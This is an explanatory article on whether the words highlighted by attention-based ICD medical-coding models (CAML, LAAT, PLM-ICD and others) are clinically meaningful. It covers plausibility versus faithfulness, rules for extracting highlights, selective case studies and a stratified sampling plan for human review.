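# Checking whether the words highlighted by a medical-coding model are clinically meaningful

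## How a coding model comes to highlight words in a hospital note

After a hospital stay, a clinical coder reads the patient's notes and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalogue with an entry for each diagnosis. Insurers pay hospitals based on these codes, and health agencies use them to count diseases. The older version, ICD-9, has about 14,000 codes, and the American edition of ICD-10 has about 69,000 for diagnoses alone.

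In automatic ICD coding, a machine-learning model does this job, or a first pass at it. The model takes in a note, usually the discharge summary of the patient's stay, and returns a list of codes. Researchers train and test most of these models on MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and on its larger successor, MIMIC-IV. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, counted an average of 1,485 tokens (here, words) and 15.9 codes per discharge summary in the MIMIC-III training data. The model has to pick those codes from 8,922. Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, found that 60% of the 8,922 occur fewer than ten times in the whole collection, which gives the model very little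 to learn from. The ICD-10 version of MIMIC-IV that Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *Beyond ICD Codes* has 122,304 summaries and 16,155 codes.

Both collections give the text and the list of codes for each stay, but neither records which words justified which code. *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the hospital's coders worked from more notes than the public MIMIC-IV collection contains. As a result, the discharge summary has no evidence for some correct codes.

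The lack of links matters because coding requires more than spotting disease names. Human coders start from an alphabetical index, check the candidate code against the ICD hierarchy, and apply official guidelines that run to 115 pages. An inpatient case takes them about half an hour, according to *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the example of sepsis, which the index lists under different codes depending on context: A22.7 if the cause is anthrax, T81.44 if the sepsis followed a procedure. A highlight on the word "sepsis" alone would look right to a physician but would not show the coder which code applies. The rules can also exclude a condition the patient has, because coders may assign codes only for conditions that actively affected the patient's care, according to *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

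A bare list of codes is of limited use to the people who have to sign it off. A coder who receives sixteen suggestions without supporting text must search the note again for each one. An auditor has to establish that the documentation supports the bill, and a predicted probability of 0.93 doesn't establish that. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) state in *MDACE* that computer-assisted coding systems must extract text that justifies the codes they generate. Systems usually try to meet this requirement by highlighting words, and most of the highlights in the research literature come from one mechanism.

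### Label-wise attention, step by step

Mullenbach and colleagues conjectured that the information that matters for a code is probably in a short snippet, that this snippet could be anywhere in the note, and that the relevant snippet would differ between codes. They therefore gave their model, CAML, a separate set of weights over the note for each code, which is called label-wise attention.

The model first turns each word into a vector, a list of 100 numbers. A filter then slides along the note and merges each run of ten neighbouring words into a new vector of 50 numbers, written $h_n$ for position $n$. These vectors, placed side by side, form a matrix $H$ that represents the whole note.

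For each code $\ell$ the model also holds a learned vector $u_\ell$ of the same length. Multiplying $u_\ell$ with $h_n$ entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for position $n$: high if the text there resembles what the model has learned to look for under that code. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights,

$$\alpha_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(H^\top u_\ell),$$

by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that all weights are positive and add up to 1. The model then uses the weights to average the token vectors into a single vector that represents the note for this one code,

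$$v_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n} h_n,$$

and computes the probability of the code from that average:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^\top v_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Here $\beta_\ell$ is another learned vector, $b_\ell$ is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the result exceeds a chosen threshold, the model assigns the code.

Training adjusts all the learned numbers until the predicted codes come close to the ones the hospital's coders assigned. The training process never includes information about where the evidence is in a note. The weights end up on whichever words help to predict codes in the training notes, and these may or may not be the words a coder would look at.

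In an invented example that ignores the ten-word window, a note has five tokens, and their scores for a pneumonia code are 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 3 | 20.09 | 0.78 |
| antibiotics | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| started | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| on | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| admission | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The highlighted word for this code is "pneumonia", with "antibiotics" a distant second. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so a two-point lead in score has become a sevenfold lead in weight.

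For every note, the model computes a full set of weights for each of the 8,922 codes, including the thousands it rejects and those for which the note contains no evidence. Each set of weights must add up to 1, so there is always something to highlight. A highlight therefore doesn't show that the model found evidence for the code.

A high weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect on the prediction. The final step multiplies each token's weight $\alpha_{\ell,n}$ by $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$ and sums the results, but the highlight doesn't show the second factor. Suppose that this factor is 0.5 for "pneumonia", 6 for "antibiotics" and 0 for the rest, and that $b_\ell$ is 0. Then "pneumonia" contributes 0.78 × 0.5, or 0.39, while "antibiotics" contributes 0.11 × 6, or about 0.63 using the unrounded weight. The model gives the code a probability of 0.74, mostly because of "antibiotics", a word that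 a reader of the highlight would hardly notice. The equations allow this, but how often trained models behave this way is an empirical question.

Two later models kept this scheme and changed the parts around it. LAAT (Vu and colleagues) replaces the sliding filter with a recurrent network that runs through the note in both directions, and adds a learned layer between the token vectors and the scores. PLM-ICD (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) keeps LAAT's attention layer but produces the token vectors with a transformer pretrained on biomedical text. Such transformers accept only about 512 tokens at a time, so PLM-ICD processes the note in segments.

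Changing the encoder affects what a highlighted word represents. In CAML, the vector at one position covers ten words. In LAAT, it can carry information from anywhere in the note, and in PLM-ICD from anywhere in the segment. Vu and colleagues give an example where coding requires this wider context. The code V10.46, a personal history of prostate cancer, needs both "past medical history" and "prostate cancer", which may be far apart. A model could put all its weight on "prostate cancer" and still have used the heading, but a reader would see two highlighted words that, on their own, suggest current cancer and a different code.

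### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) names two properties of an explanation, such as a set of highlighted words, and most later work uses the same terms. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

A highlight can make sense to a medical coder without showing which words the model relied on, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a discharge summary might contain the phrases "atrial fibrillation" and "follow-up in Tuesday clinic", and a model might correctly assign the code for atrial fibrillation. If the Tuesday clinic in the training notes was the heart-rhythm clinic, the model might have come to depend on those words. Deleting "Tuesday clinic" would then lower the code's probability from 0.9 to 0.2, while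 deleting "atrial fibrillation" would leave it at 0.9. Any coder would accept a highlight on "atrial fibrillation", even though the prediction doesn't depend on that phrase. A highlight on "Tuesday clinic" would accurately show what the model relied on, but any coder would reject it.

The example is simplified, since real models usually draw on many words at once, but the separation it illustrates is general. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) give more extreme cases in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. A concise summary in plain English can be entirely unrelated to the model's calculations, and an exact description of those calculations can be unreadable. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the prediction, whether or not the predicted code is correct.

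Which property matters depends on who is using the highlights. Plausibility is enough for an auditor checking whether the record supports one code on one bill, provided that the judgement follows the coding rules and the surrounding text supports it. If the note documents atrial fibrillation and the condition affected the patient's care, the code is justified regardless of how the model chose it. A hospital deciding whether to run the model on next year's notes needs to know what the model relies on. The Tuesday-clinic model will fail as soon as the clinic moves to Thursday, and a plausible highlight would have hidden the problem.

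Calling a highlight "clinically meaningful" is a claim about plausibility. It means that someone with medical knowledge read the words and found that they made sense as support for the code. Readers often mistake this for a claim about faithfulness, thinking that if the model looked at the right words, it must have assigned the code for the right reasons. The wording of published papers can encourage this mistake. Mullenbach and colleagues report that their attention mechanism "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment", based on one physician's ratings of snippets for 100 predicted codes. Later in the paper, they describe those snippets as the ones "most influential in the prediction of each label". The ratings are relevant to the first statement but not the second, because the physician saw the text, codes and code descriptions, but not how the model used them.

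More or better raters would not close this gap. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Evidence about faithfulness has to come from experiments on the model itself, but these have limits too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next. Researchers have also disputed since 2019 whether, and how far, attention weights explain a prediction.

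### Coding systems in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have changed the field, but not uniformly. Researchers usually score coding models by micro-F1, which combines the share of predicted codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model found, pooled over all notes. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small open language models on MIMIC-III. On the 50 most frequent codes, a model with 4 billion parameters reached at best 18.2% with prompting alone. Fine-tuning on coded notes raised its score to 72.6%, above PLM-ICD's 68.1%. On the full set of codes, PLM-ICD scored 59.7%, compared with 56.6% for the best fine-tuned language model, 54.6% for LAAT and 50.9% for CAML.

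Label-wise models do worst on rare codes. Yock and colleagues sampled 150 MIMIC-IV summaries, stratified by how rare their codes were, and tested PLM-ICD and several systems built on large language models on them. PLM-ICD had the highest micro-F1 on common codes, 0.656, but scored only 0.227 on rare ones. CodeSeeker, a pipeline running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.607 on common codes and 0.560 on rare ones. It scored close to zero on a separate set of injury and external-cause codes, which require the coder to combine several entries under the guidelines. No system did best on every set of codes, and Yock and colleagues add that newer language models may change these results.

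Many newer systems write out their support for a code instead of leaving the reader to infer it from weights. The 8-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues first copies out evidence from the note and then names the code. On MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III charts in which Cheng and colleagues had professional coders mark the supporting text, the model reached a micro-F1 of 57.2%, against 54.8% for PLM-ICD and 46.0% for Code Like Humans with GPT-5. In *ICDAGENT* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent drafts codes and the reasons for them, and a critical agent checks and refines both.

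Written reasons are easier to read than scattered highlighted tokens, but they raise the same question of whether they reflect how the model chose the code. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator trained on human explanations as an example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness, and a system trained on evidence marked by coders is similar. If the model writes the evidence before the code, the evidence can influence the code, but it may not. Motzfeldt and colleagues, whose system uses reasoning models, considered whether the reasoning traces could show how it decides, and concluded from existing research that current models' traces are not faithful.

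Attention highlights are still used for practical reasons. PLM-ICD remains a strong choice for the common codes that make up most of a hospital's coding work, and its attention weights require no extra computation because the model already calculates them to assign codes. The highlights also always point to an actual place in the note, whereas language models sometimes return "quotations" that do not match the text. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, had to write an algorithm to align such passages with the original document.

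Researchers are still measuring how good the highlights are. Li and colleagues tested highlights from CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD for faithfulness and plausibility. The highlights agreed poorly with evidence marked by medical professionals, and much less well than passages picked out by a language model. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) reports better results. Its best model, trained on human-marked evidence, found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of test cases. That measure is lenient, and it is far from clear that a coder would accept a highlight with only one correct token.

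## Turning attention weights into text a reviewer can judge

The physician who rated CAML's explanations did not see the attention weights. A typical discharge summary has well over a thousand weights for each code, most of them close to zero, and no reviewer could judge such a list. Someone has to write a rule that turns the weights into a few words of text, so the reviewer's verdict depends on that rule as well as on the model.

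In an invented example, a note contains the words "no fever acute on chronic systolic heart failure given furosemide in the emergency department today", and the model assigns the code I50.23, acute on chronic systolic heart failure. The attention weights are 0.01 for "no", 0.02 for "fever", 0.03 for "acute", 0.02 for "on", 0.05 for "chronic", 0.08 for "systolic", 0.30 for "heart", 0.12 for "failure", 0.02 for "given" and 0.15 for "furosemide", a diuretic. The rest of the note shares the remaining 0.20.

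| Rule | What the reviewer sees | What those words support |
|---|---|---|
| Best four-word sequence | heart failure given furosemide | Heart failure of unknown type and acuity |
| The same, with five words on each side | fever acute on chronic systolic **heart failure given furosemide** in the emergency department today | The full code |
| Top two tokens | heart, furosemide | No diagnosis |
| All tokens above 0.07 | systolic heart failure, furosemide | Systolic heart failure of unknown acuity |
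| Whole clinical term around the top token | acute on chronic systolic heart failure | The full code |

A strict coder would reject "heart, furosemide" and accept the last row, although the weights behind them are identical. In the second row, the window cuts off the word "no", so the patient appears to have a fever.

### Four words and their neighbours

Mullenbach and colleagues took the most important four-word sequence for each code and printed it with five words on either side. They chose four words to resemble the span a human reader would pick out. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, describe xRAC, a system for explaining the predictions of a transformer-based coding model. It also extracts a four-token sequence, the one with the highest average weight, and adds five tokens on each side. One version of xRAC takes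 its weights from attention, and the other from simple linear models trained to imitate the transformer's predictions.

This rule produces short, readable text of the same length for every code and every method, which makes blind comparisons easy. Sometimes a coder would hardly need more than the middle four of the fourteen words. In CAML's snippet for an aneurysm of a visceral artery, those four are "hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm".

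But the rule can show only one place in the note, so it misses some of the evidence when the evidence for a code is in two places. It also ranks sequences by their average attention weight, so it can highlight three irrelevant words because one word near them has a high weight.

The context causes more trouble. One of the sample questions that Kim and colleagues print is about code 521.00, unspecified dental caries (tooth decay). The first of its two snippets reads "surgical or invasive procedure left **and right heart catheterization** coronary angiogram multiple dental extractions". The bold words, which are the highest-scoring sequence, describe a heart procedure, and no coder could assign a dental code from them. The words about teeth appear only because they fall within five words of the highlight. If the best sequence had started two words earlier, the snippet would not have mentioned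 teeth.

The second snippet for the same code has the same problem, with "dental extractions" just before the bold words "s p exploratory laparotomy", an abdominal operation. One snippet comes from the attention version and the other from the linear models, but the paper does not identify which is which.

Kim and colleagues asked annotators to rate each snippet as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. An annotator who approved either of these two snippets might have been approving "dental extractions", which the rule did not select. (Even those words name a procedure, not the decay itself.) The paper doesn't report how anyone rated this item, so we can't know whether that happened. But the example shows that a rating of a snippet is not a rating of the highlight inside it, since ten of the 14 words are there because of their position.

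In CAML, it is unclear even which words should be highlighted. The model's filter spans ten words, so each attention weight belongs to a ten-word window, but the physician judged four-word sequences. Mullenbach and colleagues don't explain how they chose four words from the ten. If they took the first four, the physician would have seen the next five as context, although the model had weighted them too, and would not have seen the tenth.

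A reviewer who sees only the highlighted word "pneumonia" can't tell whether the note said "no evidence of pneumonia", and Cheng and colleagues point out that "hr" may mean "hour" or "heart rate". It is better to show the highlight in its full sentence, with its section heading, and to ask the reviewer whether the highlighted words support the code and, separately, whether the passage does.

### The top tokens, or all tokens above a threshold

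A simpler rule takes the *N* tokens with the highest weights, or the top *p* percent. Li and colleagues used both. Neither version needs human-marked evidence, and a fixed *N* gives every model the same amount of text. With a percentage, the number of selected words grows with the length of the note. One percent is 15 words in a 1,500-word note and 40 in a 4,000-word note, though the longer note need not contain more evidence for a given code.

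Both versions always return *N* words. If one word justifies the code and *N* is ten, the reviewer gets nine more words, and some of them will look like mistakes. Repeated words also take up places in the list. *The Anatomy of Evidence* describes a model that extracted "hypertension" from four locations in one note.

A large *N* can also highlight far more text than a person would mark. In the dataset that Li and colleagues built, medical professionals marked an average of 36 passages per note for about 15 codes, at 5.4 tokens each, or roughly 13 tokens per code. Their main comparison between attention highlights and this evidence uses 200 tokens. A reviewer shown 200 highlighted tokens for one code would read about fifteen times as much text as the annotators marked, and would probably find something relevant in it.

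A threshold avoids the quota by highlighting every token whose weight exceeds some value, so the highlight can be long, short or absent. Choosing that value is difficult. Cheng and colleagues tried different thresholds on some of the MDACE charts and kept the one whose highlights agreed best with the coders.

The result depends on how much evidence those coders marked. For hospital billing, the coders in MDACE marked only enough to justify each code. For physicians' billing, a second team tried to mark all of it. For a model trained to attend to the marked words, the best threshold was 0.06 on the first set and 0.02 on the second. Since the weights for a code add up to 1, at most 16 tokens can exceed 0.06, while as many as 49 can exceed 0.02. Part of the gap may come from training, because a model that learns to cover more words has to give each of them less weight. Using one set's threshold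 on the other would greatly change the length of the highlights.

Thresholds also cut phrases short. In a sample of 50 highlights from the hospital-billing set, Cheng and colleagues found that the model reproduced 30 of 33 single-token evidence spans exactly, but only 3 of 17 longer ones. It returned "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease" and "compartment" for "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity". A physician will fill in the missing words without noticing, but a coder who applies the rules strictly may reject the highlight.

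Sometimes no token's attention weight exceeds the threshold, so the highlight is empty. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) found in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that attention highlights from a standard model were empty in 21.1% of cases. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies each attention weight by a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to that token, and it reduced the figure to 3.0%. An empty highlight is arguably less misleading than ten irrelevant words, but dropping the empty cases before the review makes the highlights look better than they are. This effect is smaller if reviewers see only codes the model assigned. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, the codes with empty highlights had very low predicted probabilities, averaging 0.002 for one model and 0.102 for the other.

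Another option is to pool the tokens from several models. *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* (2025) reports that three models together recovered more of the marked evidence than any single model, while adding few extra tokens. This suits an auditor who wants every relevant passage. But a pooled highlight no longer shows what any one model attended to, and a good rating for it is weak evidence about the model a hospital is about to install.

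### Whole clinical entities

*Less is More* (Douglas, Gan and colleagues, 2025) repairs clipped phrases with a second model that finds clinical entities in the note. An entity is a complete mention of a disorder, finding, procedure, medication or relevant circumstance, including details such as severity and side of the body. Another model removes entities that the note negates or mentions only as hypothetical. The coding model then reads only the remaining entities and the section headings. AttInGrad picks out the important tokens, and any entity that contains one becomes a highlight. If the top token is "Heart", the reviewer sees "Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction".

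Douglas and colleagues compared these highlights with the evidence in MDACE, counting only codes that the model had predicted correctly. About 65% matched the coders' evidence exactly, the same share as for a model that read the full text. Compared with the full-text model, fewer highlights contained only part of the marked evidence (6.9% versus 19.5%), and more contained all of it plus some extra words (20.4% versus 9.7%). The extra words, typically two, often mattered for the code. For M75.02, which is specific to the left shoulder, the coder had marked "frozen shoulder", while the entity was "left frozen shoulder".

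This is the most readable kind of highlight for a reviewer, and probably the best choice for an auditor who only has to check the bill. However, the entity finder adds the extra words. If the coding model's weight was only on "shoulder", the reviewer also sees "left" and may wrongly conclude that the model distinguished left from right. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the evidence more plausible without directly addressing faithfulness.

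The entity finder also makes mistakes. Its F1 score, counting only exact boundary matches, was 83.5% for disorders but 69.5% for circumstances such as smoking or past operations. One author, who has a medical degree, annotated the notes used to train it, and professional coders have not validated the annotations.

A complete phrase can be persuasive even when the code is wrong. Douglas and colleagues examined 200 codes that the model assigned but the reference did not contain, and judged that the highlighted entity fully covered the code's description in 45% of them. The human coders may have missed some of these codes, but a reviewer who sees only the highlight cannot tell which.

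### Word fragments and missing characters

Transformer models such as PLM-ICD split uncommon words into pieces, and each piece gets its own weight. *The Anatomy of Evidence* gives the example of "pirin", a highlighted fragment of "aspirin". Capital letters make the splitting worse. The word "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" (too much bilirubin in the blood) became nine pieces: HYP, ER, BI, LI, R, UB, IN, EM and IA. Neither of the two models examined highlighted them.

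The paper doesn't establish why, but a threshold could cause such a miss. If the word's total weight of 0.27 is spread evenly over nine pieces, each piece gets 0.03, which is below a threshold of 0.06. As a single piece, the word would have passed.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* recommends highlighting entire words, which requires deciding how to combine the weights of each word's pieces. Adding the weights gets the nine-piece word highlighted but favours long words in general. Averaging them leaves that word at 0.03, and taking the highest weight gives a result between the two. Any of these methods is defensible if the study states it and applies it throughout.

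Edin and colleagues found that attention often favoured punctuation and similar tokens, which made up 32.2% of the MDACE test notes but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised the F1 score of attention highlights against that evidence from 36.5% to 40.2%. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) shows a highlight on "and" for a postoperative wound infection. Filtering out such tokens makes the page easier to read, but the reviewer can no longer see that the model gave them weight.

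The text may have changed before the model read it. Mullenbach and colleagues removed every token that contained no letters, and one of their snippets for systolic heart failure reads "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo". It appears to be missing the value for "ef", the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The "s p" in the dental example was originally "s/p", short for "status post", meaning that the patient has already had the procedure. Reviewers should see the original note with the highlight mapped back onto it.

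### What to fix before the review

There are many rules for turning attention weights into highlights, and anyone who tries several and then looks at the results can find one that makes the model look better than it is. The rule should therefore be final before the first reviewer sees a highlight. If the rule needs a trial run, the review should exclude the notes used for it.

The written record should include the unit (fragment, word, sequence or entity), how fragments were combined, the highlight's length or the rule that sets it, the amount of context, and the value of any threshold. It should also include what happens to empty highlights and which tokens the rule ignores.

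The word "unsupervised" can obscure where the threshold came from. Edin and colleagues trained models without any marked evidence, but they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score against the marked evidence in MDACE's 60 validation notes. A hospital without such notes can't tune a threshold this way and shouldn't expect the same highlights.

A usable methods entry might read: "We summed the weights of each word's fragments to get the word's weight, and showed every word above 0.05 in bold, in its original sentence and under its section heading. We chose 0.05 because it gave the best F1 score on 60 notes with coder-marked evidence. None of these notes is in the review. If no word is highlighted, we count that as a failure."

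## Choosing the cases, and what a few examples can show

Once the highlighting rule is final, researchers have to choose which highlights people will look at. Many pick two or three, print them in a paper's figure, and conclude that the model's explanations are good.

*TransICD* (Biswas, Pham and Zhang, 2021) is a typical case. It trains a transformer with label-wise attention on the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-III. A figure shows the same excerpt from a discharge summary twice, shaded first by the weights for code 599.0 (urinary tract infection) and then by the weights for 36.15 (a type of coronary artery bypass). For the first code, the words "urinary tract infection" get high weights. For the second, those words get little weight and "coronary artery" gets more. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is "highly correlated to the features that a human would have looked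 for". They don't explain how they chose the note or the two codes.

The first highlight is fine, but a text search for the name of the code would have found the same three words. The second is weaker than it looks, because the excerpt lists "coronary artery disease" among the diagnoses but doesn't mention a bypass. Many people with this disease never have the operation, so a coder could not assign 36.15 from those words. A reader who knows that surgeons treat the disease with bypass grafts will fill in the connection without noticing that it is missing from the excerpt.

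Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding*, print eight highlights from their model, HiLAT. Three are successes, all from one discharge summary. One of these is for code 88.56, "Coronary arteriography using two catheters", where the highlighted words include "cardiac catherization where two stents". The "two" in the note refers to stents, not catheters, but a reader could easily mistake it for a match. The other five highlights are failures, which is unusually candid, and Liu and colleagues add that the field needs an objective evaluation of such explanations. But they don't say how they chose either group, so the five failures out of eight (63%) can't be taken as HiLAT's overall failure rate. The same caution applies to the two TransICD examples, which are both successes.

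Case studies of this kind are still common. *Structured Information Matters* (2025), which adds a graph of the patient's problems and treatments to PLM-ICD, lists a case study of the model's explanations among its four contributions.

The habit extends beyond medical coding. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining machine-learning models, published at twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence that the explanations were good, 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved domain experts. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, so it may be below 33% now.

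Cheng and colleagues point out that before MDACE, there was no public reference evidence to score highlights against, so medical-coding researchers could only illustrate that theirs looked reasonable. That explains why they printed examples, but not why they didn't choose them at random.

### How little two good examples prove

Suppose that a researcher does draw *n* highlights at random, and all of them turn out to be good. If the true failure rate is $f$, the probability of this happening is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound:

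$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Random highlights, all good | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

Two good examples are compatible with a model whose highlights fail more than three times out of four. Even 20 good examples are compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. If only 18 of the 20 are good, the failure rate could be as high as 28%.

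These bounds hold only for random draws. If the author looked through some highlights and picked the best, there is no bound. For example, if only 30% of a poor model's highlights are good and an author browses ten of them, the chance of finding no good highlight is $0.7^{10}$, or 3%, and the chance of finding exactly one is 12%. The author therefore has an 85% chance of finding at least two, which is enough for a figure.

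Suppose 90% of an excellent model's highlights are good, compared with 30% of a poor model's. Two random highlights would both be good 81% of the time for the excellent model and 9% of the time for the poor one. Two random successes are therefore decent evidence that the model is excellent, because they are nine times as likely under that model. But if an author picks the best two of ten highlights, both will be good almost every time for the excellent model and 85% of the time for the poor one, so readers learn almost nothing about which model produced them.

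Ten is also far too low an estimate of how many highlights are available. The TransICD test set has 1,729 discharge summaries with an average of six codes each, so there are over 10,000 pairs of a summary and a correct code. If only 1% of these pairs had good highlights, there would still be about a hundred to choose from.

An author can favour easy cases without being dishonest. With half a page to fill, the author wants a short excerpt, a diagnosis that readers will recognise, and a highlight that stands out in print, and easy cases are more likely to provide these.

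### Easy codes flatter the model

Some codes are much easier to find evidence for than others. *The Anatomy of Evidence* counted the evidence spans that coders marked for each code in MDACE, and the distinct wordings among them. I10 (essential hypertension) has 133 spans but only 8 distinct wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN". Z87.891 (personal history of nicotine dependence) has 20 spans and 19 distinct wordings, including "smoking history", "former smoker" and "the distant past".

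A list of eight strings would find every marked mention of hypertension (I10), but a string search would do badly on past smoking (Z87.891), where almost every mention is worded differently. A good highlight for hypertension therefore shows that the model can do what a text search can do, while one for past smoking shows that it can handle varied language. One hundred good highlights for hypertension still wouldn't show that it can handle varied language. The table above would put the failure rate below 3%, but only for the kind of case the researcher sampled.

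TransICD has trouble with this sort of code. Biswas and colleagues report that the model often labels tobacco use disorder (305.1) as a history of tobacco use (V15.82, the older counterpart of Z87.891). It also confuses arterial with venous catheterization. A highlight on "tobacco" would look equally convincing for the right code and the wrong one. A sceptical reader would want to see the highlights for these codes, but the figure shows a urinary tract infection instead.

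*The Anatomy of Evidence* also measured how many of the words in a code's official description appear in the evidence that coders marked for it. The overlap was close to zero for most codes, though it was high for some, such as snoring and pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart). When the models' evidence matched the coders' exactly, it was often a well-defined term such as "anemia", "osteoarthritis" or "hypertension". A figure showing the model's neatest highlights will tend to contain such terms, which are unrepresentative of the catalogue of codes.

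Many case studies exclude rare codes by design. Biswas and colleagues report that 87.5% of the codes in MIMIC-III appear on fewer than 100 discharge summaries. TransICD and HiLAT cover only the 50 most frequent codes, so neither paper could have shown highlights for a rare one.

A simple safeguard is to search the text of the same cases for each code's name and common abbreviations. If the search finds the relevant words as well as the model's attention does, the examples are too easy to show that the attention does more than match keywords. Nauta and colleagues describe a similar problem in image recognition, where highlights meant to explain a model's decisions can look very much like the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in any picture without using the model.

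### Wrongly predicted codes

The most useful part of Liu and colleagues' paper is a set of four codes that HiLAT assigned and the hospital's coders did not.

| Code assigned by HiLAT | What the note contains | Why the code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acute respiratory failure | "dyspnea" (shortness of breath) | A symptom alone doesn't justify the diagnosis |
| Severe sepsis | "possible septic physiology" | The model missed the meaning of "possible" |
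| Insertion of endotracheal tube | The patient was intubated | Coders record this only if no ventilation follows |
| Ventilation for less than 96 hours | Intubation and weaning from the ventilator | The patient came off the ventilator after seven days |

These reasons come from Liu and colleagues. All four highlights are medically related to their codes, so someone who checked only for that would probably approve them. The third is especially easy to approve by mistake because the event in the code's name really happened, and rejecting it requires knowing a coding rule rather than medicine.

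Highlights matter most when the model's code is wrong. A persuasive highlight for a correct code saves the coder a minute of searching, but one for a wrong code can lead the coder to accept a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have, and the hospital to bill for it. An irrelevant highlight would be better in that case, since it would prompt the coder to look again. An evaluation restricted to correct codes counts every persuasive highlight as a success and leaves out the harmful ones.

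Wrong predictions are also common. HiLAT's best version had a precision of 71.9%, so about 28 of every 100 codes it assigned were not on the hospital's list. If, to use invented figures, highlights were persuasive for 90% of its correct codes and 60% of its wrong ones, then of 100 assigned codes, about 65 would be correct with a persuasive highlight and about 17 would be wrong with one. A coder who saw a persuasive highlight could be 79% sure that the code was right, compared with 72% before looking. If highlights were persuasive for 90% of the wrong codes too, they would not help the coder tell right codes from wrong ones. A study that left out the wrong codes would report that 90% of highlights were persuasive in both cases.

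The invented 60% may be close to realistic, since Douglas and colleagues' highlights fully covered the code's description for 45% of the codes missing from the reference.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* reports that earlier evaluations against marked evidence included the codes that models predicted correctly and the codes they missed, but not the ones they predicted wrongly. Coders mark no evidence for a code they don't assign, so there is nothing to compare a wrong code's highlights with. But in daily use, coders see the wrong codes and not the missed ones. The paper recommends that studies at least report how many wrong predictions they left out. Studies could do more, since a count doesn't describe the highlights for those predictions, and a human reviewer can judge them without marked evidence.

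The reviewer should also judge whether the code is really wrong. Cheng and colleagues' coders assigned 3,414 codes to the hospital-billing charts in MDACE, and 1,044 of them were not among the original MIMIC-III codes. Coding standards may have changed since the original coding, and the original coders may have overlooked some conditions. So a "false positive" in MIMIC-III is sometimes a code that a professional would accept today, in which case the highlight should be persuasive.

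### A sampling plan

A better procedure is to divide the cases (each one note paired with one code) into groups, called strata, and draw at random from each. Three properties matter most.

The first is how often the code occurs in the training data. Reasonable bands are 100 notes or more, 10 to 99, and fewer than 10. The second is whether the note contains the code's name. A script can check this, but it needs everyday names and abbreviations as well as the official description, since few physicians write "essential (primary) hypertension". The third is whether the model's prediction was correct, wrong or missed. The last two properties together separate quite different tests:

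| Prediction | Name in the note | Name not in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A text search might do as well | The model had to use other words |
| Wrong | The note may rule the condition out or place it in the past | The model may have taken a symptom or a drug for the diagnosis |
| Missed | The model rejected a code with obvious evidence | The summary may contain no evidence |

Wrong predictions deserve particular attention when the note names the condition, because the highlight will often be that name. TransICD's preprocessing removes all tokens shorter than three characters, including "no". "No pneumonia" therefore reaches the model as "pneumonia", and the model can't distinguish the two.

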